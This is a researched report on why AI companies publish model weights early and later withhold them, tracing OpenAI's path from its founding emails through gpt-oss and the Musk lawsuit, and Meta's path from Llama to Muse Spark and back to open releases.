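# Opening AI Models Early and Closing Them Later: Cases, Motives and Safety Promises

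## What it means to open a model, and what can be undone

Several companies that build AI models have published early models for anyone to download, gained users and outside developers that way, and then kept later models to themselves. Some have since started publishing again. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen3.8, then its most capable model, for download in August 2026. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without making it available for download.

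Before the August release, Alibaba had never opened a model of its top "Max" rank, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). But customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's apps and its paid interface for programmers, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The company promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

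### Weights, access and licences

Alibaba's August release was a set of files made up mostly of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only about 95 billion for any one piece of text. Anyone with the weights and computers large enough to hold them can run the model. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose.

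An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition for scientific work. The developer must also supply the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A researcher can then see the probability the model assigns to every possible next unit of text, whereas users of a closed model see only what the company's server sends back.

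A closed model's weights stay private. Customers use the model through the developer's products or through an API, an interface that lets outside programs use a service its owner can change or withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, ranks release options by how much access outsiders get. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next levels are models available only inside a single app, models with an API, and models that customers can fine-tune through the API without getting the weights. Models with downloadable weights rank above these, and the highest levels are releases that also include the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

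People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term usually does not fit. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes its four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Weights alone allow only some study and modification. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, points out that rebuilding a model with a different mix of data or another architecture requires the training data and recipe. Developers seldom release them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the account of training data that the definition requires.

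A licence is the contract that sets out what people may do with the weights once they have them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, separates permissive licences from custom ones. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, users may run, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions, such as a separate deal for companies above a certain revenue or a list of forbidden uses. Qwen3.8 has a custom licence, which Qwen's download page lists only as "qwen3.8-max". Courts have yet to test many of these terms, and someone who has the files can still run the model even if they ignore the terms.

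### One model, one direction

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases of weights "one-directional". A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Tse and colleagues are not hostile to openness, since one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

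Releasing a model is hard to undo because people can copy it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that determined users can still get it if somebody has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere. Björkegren (2026) recounts an example in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers who applied. By 3 March, the weights had leaked to the public. Meta at first fought to have the copies removed, but in July it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

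A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model. With a hosted model, it can choose who gets access, watch for abuse and roll back a bad release. If it finds a fault, it can fix the copy on its servers, and every customer gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can issue a corrected version, but users may never install it. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, such as the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer's loss of control also benefits users, because no supplier can take the model away, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight.

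A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later. Having that choice is valuable in itself (option value), but it lasts only while the weights stay secret. Theft would have much the same effect as publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

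### A policy can go either way

None of this commits the developer to publishing its next model. A publishing policy mostly covers models that do not exist yet, and the company makes a new decision about each one.

Lambert's survey of licences has examples of terms becoming more permissive and less permissive. Google attached use restrictions to the first three generations of its Gemma models and released the fourth under Apache 2.0. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, then released GLM-5.3 in August under terms that require a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. Meta moved away from open weights and back to them in 2026. *Project Greenhouse* concludes that organisations that build on other people's models have no guarantee that improved versions will keep coming under the same licence, and that later ones may be closed altogether.

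Calling a company "open" can mean that it has published some models, which it cannot undo, or that it intends to publish more, a plan it can drop at the next launch.

### Three kinds of closing

People use "closing" for three different acts, and these leave existing users in very different positions.

Withdrawing API access is the harshest way to close a model. The model runs only on its owner's servers, so every program that depends on it stops working, and customers have no older copy to use instead. Governments can also force a withdrawal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government pulled Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026. Hosted access can also come back. Fable 5 was among the models whose prices Mozilla compared in August.

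Relicensing means issuing new versions under stricter or looser terms than earlier ones. Stricter terms don't affect people who are content with the version they have. A company that downloaded GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence can keep using, changing and selling it, whatever the terms of GLM-5.3. It can also start a fork, an independent continuation from the last openly licensed version. Forking a model takes a great deal of computing as well as the programmers that any software fork needs. Anything beyond further training of the finished weights also requires the data and recipe, which the developer probably never published. *Project Greenhouse* says that an organisation in that position is at a "dead end".

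The right to keep using an old version also depends on its licence. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permissions perpetually and irrevocably. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed the company to restrict use remotely, so people who have those files have a weaker claim to keep using them.

Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, the successor to Qwen3.8. Users of Qwen3.8 still have that model, and it works as well as it did before. But while other models get better, Qwen3.8 will improve only if its users do the work themselves.

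Published weights can age quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla estimates that the usual lag is about 4.4 months. By its figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

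That is the lag of open models as a group, which keeps gaining new models. A single published model without a successor falls further behind. At the same rate, closed models would pull ahead of it by a further factor of 2^(12/5.5), roughly 4.5, in one year. The calculation is crude, and the old model will still be good at the tasks it already does well. A year without a new version may hardly matter to a company that sorts invoices, but it could be ruinous for one that sells a coding assistant in competition with others.

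When a developer withholds a model's successor, the effect on users depends largely on whether another developer publishes a stronger model and how hard it is to switch. Switching includes rewriting instructions, repeating tests and redoing any fine-tuning. If this takes little work, the withheld successor is an inconvenience, but if it takes a lot, users who have built on one family of models may find it cheaper to pay for the closed successor than to leave.

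Few users could run a model the size of Qwen3.8 on their own machines, but they can rent it from a hosting company. Open weights give these users some protection too, because if one host drops the model, another can offer it, provided the licence allows that.

### Why developers open and why they close

One reason to publish a model's weights is to get more people using it. Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This is an example of delayed opening, in which a developer first offers a model as a closed service and publishes the weights later. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this could make business sense because other organisations could then run K3 on their own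 machines, helping it reach far more users than Moonshot could serve.

Publishing may also help with hiring, since many researchers want their work to be visible outside the company. Lambert gives a distinctive career path as one personal reason for working on open models. Outsiders can also improve the models they download by finding faults, adapting them to neglected languages or specialised trades, and publishing variants, as happened on a large scale with Llama. The developer can learn from this work without paying for it, though useful improvements are not guaranteed.

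A less obvious reason is that a free model can help a company sell something else. A company gains when a complement, a product that makes its own more valuable, becomes cheap or free, as carmakers do when petrol gets cheaper. Lambert includes big companies that want to "commoditize their complements" among the supporters of open models. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing that models can run on. Before it planned new charges in August 2026, developers paid to host its models on Alibaba's cloud and mostly paid nothing to run them in their own data centres, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). A free model could therefore bring customers to a paid service. Foster calls openness with commercial motives "strategic market openness". Other supporters on Lambert's list care more about scientific progress, or do not want a few companies to control the technology.

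Protecting revenue is another reason to close a model. Anyone with enough computers can host an open-weight model and undercut its developer, and Björkegren cites two papers that found open models offered for 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equal ability. Some developers use the licence to keep a share of the income. Moonshot requires companies with annual sales above $20 million that sell Kimi K3 as a service to make a separate deal, which can cost them up to 30 per cent. Rivals can also study published weights, fine-tune them and sell the result without paying for the original training.

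The remaining reason to close a model is that releasing it may be dangerous. If a published model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, its developer can neither recall it nor keep its safeguards in place. OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, raised such worries when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and it kept the weights of GPT-3 private. Björkegren writes that some observers noticed the secrecy began just as the models were becoming economically useful. A more capable model could do more harm if released and can make its developer more money if kept private, so safety and profit tend to favour closing at the same time.

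## OpenAI: a founding promise, closed models and a partial return

Outsiders seldom learn what a developer's leaders told each other about when to publish and when to stop. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk, one of its founders and early donors, sued the others in 2024, and the case made years of their emails public. In one exchange from January 2016, three weeks after they launched OpenAI, two founders accepted that it would one day share less.

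### What the founders promised

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed an AI laboratory to Musk in May 2015. He suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But in June he wrote that there would be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

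In a November email to Musk, Altman described a more formal check. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email in a blog post about its dispute with Musk. In his reply, Musk questioned the corporate structure and did not comment on the rule.

The founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that day that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. This pledge did not require researchers to publish, mention model weights or make an exception for dangerous work. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

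The announcement was also meant to help OpenAI recruit. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman three days before the launch. OpenAI could not outbid other employers. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, the co-founder who handled job offers, told Musk that the founding team received $275,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's investments. One candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook, and a member of the team had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. The freedom to publish may have made up some of the difference for researchers who wanted others to read and use their work.

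### The email of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016, a person whose name is redacted in the court files wrote to Musk to challenge the interviews in which he, Altman and others had praised open-source AI. The writer argued that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research.

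Sutskever answered within the hour. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable so fast that nobody has time to respond. He argued that if this could happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he concluded, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, which did not require sharing the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup."

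The exchange is strong evidence that Sutskever, a leading founder, expected OpenAI to share less over time, and that Musk, who had promised to cover any shortfall in funding, did not object. It is less clear what Musk had thought through, because his one-word reply does not show which of Sutskever's points he had in mind. Altman and Brockman also received the email, but the archive contains no reply from either.

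Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to share at first and danger as a reason to stop later. He did not mention customers or revenue, and OpenAI had neither at the time. People who cite the email as proof that the founders always meant to close their models for profit are adding a motive he did not state.

The email is more awkward for OpenAI as an employer. A researcher who accepts lower pay to work in the open loses part of what they took the job for if the openness ends, and Sutskever already expected that to happen. It is unclear how much the recruits knew.

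The founders were willing to disclose the safety reservation. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired magazine asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording, which did not mention recruitment.

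When Musk sued eight years after Sutskever's email, OpenAI (2024) replied with a post that quoted the email to show that Musk had understood the plan. The quotation in the body of the post ended in an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment, although OpenAI reproduced the full email at the end.

### Money, and a clause in the charter

In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. In July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders could not raise that much in donations, and they began to discuss a for-profit company.

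Nine days after Sutskever's email, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. They were discussing OpenAI's legal structure, but the same worry is also a reason not to publish.

Musk wanted control of the for-profit company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That April OpenAI published a charter setting out the principles it would follow on the way to AGI. In it, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

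The clause turned Sutskever's forecast into a public policy, which anyone who joined or funded OpenAI after April 2018 could read. It was also very vague, because OpenAI did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before it stopped publishing, who would decide, or whether it would publish the model later if the danger proved small. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons, although its leaders had by then spent nine months discussing how to raise billions of dollars.

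### GPT-2: withheld, then released in full

OpenAI first applied the clause to GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. On 14 February 2019 it described the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version with 124 million. It withheld the rest, citing the charter, because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

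OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, publishing one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Between releases it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers studying how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

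By then the delay offered less protection than in February, because two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own copy of the full model and put it online in August.

The GPT-2 episode fits the safety explanation best. OpenAI named a danger, withheld the larger versions while it looked for signs of that danger, and published them when it found none. It was not selling access to GPT-2, so it made no direct sales from the delay, though the dramatic announcement brought it a great deal of publicity.

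### GPT-3: a paid service

OpenAI's structure and funding changed before it finished the next model. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The paper described the model's design, its size (175 billion weights) and the mix of text it was trained on, but OpenAI did not release the weights. On 11 June, it offered access through an API, at first to a limited group of approved users.

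In the launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. OpenAI also argued that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, so an API would make it useful to more people. The last reason was safety, because OpenAI could cut off a user who caused harm. That September, Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave it deeper access than any paying customer had.

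These reasons are compatible, and all of them could be sincere, but later events help to separate them. In February 2023 Meta reported that a Llama model with 13 billion weights, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, beat GPT-3 on most tests, and the Llama weights leaked within days. After that, publishing GPT-3 would have added little to what a malicious user could already do. OpenAI still kept the weights private, and in January 2024 it switched off the original GPT-3 models on its API. GPT-2 is still available to anyone, but the 2020 version of GPT-3 is now unavailable outside the companies that hold the files. Fear of misuse can hardly explain why OpenAI continued to withhold the weights. Revenue does not explain it well either, because the old model was worth little by 2024. OpenAI may have seen no benefit in publishing it.

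### GPT-4: the details go too

With GPT-4, announced on 14 March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing key technical details as well as weights. The model's technical report included test scores and a long account of risks, but omitted its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

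The next day, Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons at that point, and that safety would become more important as models grew more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

Sutskever's answer is the most direct evidence of motive for any of these decisions. In his 2016 email, he had expected danger to end the sharing. Seven years later, he said that competition was the main reason for withholding GPT-4's details and that safety would later become as important a reason. This does not show that the safety argument was a pretence in 2016, or in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 on safety grounds and then released it. But OpenAI's charter had given safety as the only reason for future secrecy, and by Sutskever's account the company withheld GPT-4's details mainly to protect its lead.

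OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models. It released CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, in 2021, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, in 2022. It kept its general-purpose language models closed, and its business came to depend on them.

### gpt-oss: a return one level down

On 5 August 2025, after almost six years without releasing an open language model, OpenAI published two under the name gpt-oss. Hugging Face, which hosts them, announced the release the same day in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights, uses 5.1 billion of them for any one piece of text, and runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion weights, uses 3.6 billion at a time, and fits on a good laptop. Both carry the permissive Apache 2.0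 licence, but OpenAI did not publish the training data.

Neither model was OpenAI's flagship. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, released that April. Two days after releasing the two models, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, and kept its weights private.

The policy change had begun in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models. Answering questions on Reddit, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing strategy was not the top priority. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published.

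When it announced gpt-oss, OpenAI said open models would help developers who needed to run a model on their own machines, and organisations in poorer countries or with small budgets that could not pay for closed models. It also wanted people to have capable open models made in the United States, a clear reference to the Chinese ones. It presented gpt-oss as a complement to its paid service, which it recommended to developers who wanted a model that could handle images or came with built-in tools.

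On this view, OpenAI gave up little revenue by releasing gpt-oss. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server would not have bought access to GPT-5 through an API, and without gpt-oss it might have built its systems on a model from Alibaba or Meta.

OpenAI quickly followed up in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, the same two models further trained to sort content according to a written policy. But OpenAI's list of releases has nine entries between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and it describes none of them as open-weight.

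OpenAI still uses gpt-oss-120b, its 2025 open-weight model. In August 2026 it reported how fast its new Jalapeño chip runs the model in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. An open-weight model suits this purpose because rival chipmakers can run it too and compare results.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit might have shown whether a founding promise like OpenAI's is legally binding. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, asking for an order requiring OpenAI to keep its research and technology available to the public. He withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court in August.

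Musk's federal case centered on his donations to OpenAI, which totaled $38 million according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), although other accounts put the sum at about $44 million or $45 million. He argued that the money had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted it for a particular charitable purpose and was legally required to use it only for that purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, but she said the case would depend on whether such a trust existed, Fortune (2025) reported.

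She sent the case to trial in January 2026. Her ruling cited a November 2017 entry from Brockman's private journal, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In the entry, Brockman acknowledged that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit if they were going to turn it into a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, a few months later. This damaged OpenAI's position on its corporate structure but had no direct bearing on whether it had to publish its models.

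Openness was a secondary issue at the trial. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI gave up its commitment to open-sourcing and safety and enriched its insiders. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. They also said his gifts had come without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. By this stage Musk was asking for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, for Altman and Brockman to be removed, and for the for-profit company to be broken up. None of these remedies would have required OpenAI to release model weights.

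On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk testified that he had discovered the full extent of the change only in 2022. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the for-profit arm and Microsoft's first investment had both been public knowledge since 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

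The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether the gifts had created a trust. The court also left open whether a donor may enforce such a trust. The Next Web notes that the conventional legal view leaves enforcement to state authorities. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit and had instead negotiated safety conditions with OpenAI when he approved its restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring left the non-profit with about 26 per cent of the new company.

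Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so. Gonzalez Rogers indicated that an appeal would be hard to win, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

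## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark and back to open weights

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made no founding promise to publish its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models more loudly than the head of any other large technology company, but he never promised to publish every one. Meta also risked less revenue than OpenAI by publishing models, because in 2024 about 98 per cent of its revenue came from advertising and it did not yet sell access to its models.

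### A leak, then a commercial licence

The first Llama models had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and their licence allowed only non-commercial research. The weights leaked in early March 2023 through a link on the message board 4chan, and programmers began building on them despite Meta's takedown requests. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest model on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of Llama that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions.

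In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risk of misuse. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2. The leak may have hastened the release by showing how much outsiders would do with the weights, but it did not force Meta to publish, because Llama 2 was a new model that Meta could have kept private. Zuckerberg had already told investors in April that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on the tools Meta used.

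The Llama 2 licence allowed commercial use, with exceptions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies were that big, among them Apple, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The limit applied only to user numbers at release, so a start-up that passed 700 million users later could keep using Llama 2 for free. But each new version of Llama came with its own licence and release date, so Meta could apply the limit again using newer user numbers.

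Meta also banned a list of uses for Llama 2 and barred users from using its output to improve other language models. It lifted the restriction on output with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the name of any resulting model began with "Llama". Two months later, it excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the licence for Llama 3.2's image-reading models.

Meta also hoped to earn some money from Llama. In July 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta a share of what they earned from reselling Llama, though he did not expect much money soon. Court papers from a copyright case confirmed in 2025 that some companies hosting Llama shared revenue with Meta.

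### The letter of July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion weights, and Meta described it as the first open model to match the best closed ones. Zuckerberg published a letter with the release, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Much of the letter is about what developers and the world would gain from open models, but he also explained why giving away such an expensive model was good for Meta.

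According to Time, Zuckerberg gave Meta's long struggle with Apple as one reason for his commitment to open source. Meta reaches most of its users through their phones, and Apple decides what iPhone apps may do and takes a cut of Meta's App Store revenue. Zuckerberg did not want Meta's next products to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

He also wanted Llama to become the industry standard, so that outside developers would write software for it and find cheaper ways to run it, and Meta could use their work. Meta had done the same with its server and data centre designs, which it published through the Open Compute Project. Suppliers adopted the designs, and Zuckerberg wrote that this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

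Zuckerberg argued that Meta would lose little by publishing its models, because competition was so close that no single model gave its owner a large advantage for long. Meta also did not rely on selling models for its income. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", he wrote (quoted in Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In the terms used earlier, Llama was a complement to Meta's apps and advertising.

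Zuckerberg suggested that rivals with closed models might be warning about open models, and lobbying against them, because they need to sell access. If so, Meta's own enthusiasm for openness might fade once it sold access to its models too.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders can find and fix accidental faults more easily in open systems. He also argued that governments and large companies could restrain smaller actors who deliberately misused the models, by running the same models with far more computing power. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group Control AI, told Time that this overlooked how much easier attack can be than defence, since an attacker has to succeed only once. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that some of the large actors are authoritarian states.

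The letter was also politically useful. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that could have restricted what Meta published, and investors who praised the letter were campaigning against such laws.

### What Zuckerberg declined to promise

Zuckerberg was more careful in interviews that year than in the letter, which on its own might have led readers to expect Meta to publish its best models indefinitely. In January 2024 he told The Verge that Meta would lean towards open source for as long as that made sense and was responsible, and that he did not want to be locked into it by something he had once said.

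In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made. He said Meta would stop publishing its models if they developed qualitatively different capabilities and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. He also said that Meta publishes much of its underlying software but not Instagram's code, and that the economics of publishing a model would be trickier if the model itself became the product. He did not think Meta had reached that point.

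Zuckerberg had named both of the usual reasons for closing a model, danger and revenue, a year before Meta began to change course. Developers who built on Llama could have learned from the interviews, though not from the letter alone, that the supply of new versions was uncertain.

### Llama 4 and a new laboratory

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It also announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it has not released. The reception was poor. Meta had advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

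Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the models on the answers to benchmark tests, which Meta denied. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", because the team used different versions of the model for different tests. His complaint is about how Meta chose which results to show, and it does not establish that the test answers were in the training data. Zuckerberg has since accepted that the models were disappointing. In September 2026 he said that Meta had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

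In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta recruited for the unit with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In mid-July the New York Times reported that the unit's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was unchanged and that it would keep training both open and closed models.

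Zuckerberg published another letter on 30 July 2025, about "personal superintelligence", AI more capable than people that helps each user pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan read this as a sign that Meta might soon publish less.

On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had never published everything. The public letter had given only safety as a reason for caution, but on the call he also cited competition. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, he said, and Meta had to ask whether publishing them would mainly help competitors.

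### Muse Spark

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta kept the weights private. At first the public could use the model only through the Meta AI app and website, while selected partners had early access to an API. Meta also withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, whereas it had described Llama 3.1 in a long technical paper.

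Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. It scored 52, behind models from Google and OpenAI at 57 and one from Anthropic at 53.

Meta presented the closure as temporary. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported that Meta hoped to release later versions openly. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as writing that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Neither statement included a date or specified which versions would be open.

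Meta's other statements from the period give some support to a safety explanation. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026) concluded that the safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI". Those safeguards included protections around the hosted service, which people who download weights can leave out, so the finding does not establish whether the weights alone would have been safe to publish.

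Reporters suggested that Meta's market position explained the closed release. The Next Web inferred that a company trying to catch up could not risk showing rivals its technical advances. It also noted that Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital investment for 2026, up from $72.22 billion in 2025. *Life After Llama* described the private API preview as a first step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

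These are inferences, but Zuckerberg's remarks make them plausible. He told Patel in 2024 that a model that became a product would be harder to give away, and he told investors in 2025 that publishing might mostly help competitors. Muse Spark quickly became a product. Version 1.1, released on 9 July, was the first that outside programmers could reach through a general API (Willison, 2026). Meta could no longer safely claim, as the 2024 letter had, that publishing models does not undercut its revenue.

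Zuckerberg later implied that Meta had paused open releases partly because it was still getting the laboratory going, a reason separate from competition and safety. The new team had rebuilt its software, model design and data from scratch in nine months, and it had already delayed Muse Spark after the model fell short of rivals in internal tests.

### Glimmer in August, Spark in October

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, "The Future is for Everyone", arguing that the greatest danger from AI is that too few people will control it. He wrote that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes the passage.

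Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer the same day. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark, a method called distillation. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026), which is more permissive than any licence it had used for Llama, with no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden uses.

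Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. This was a larger concession, since Meta appeared to be promising its flagship. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that version 1.2 was only days old and was the most advanced model Meta had on the market.

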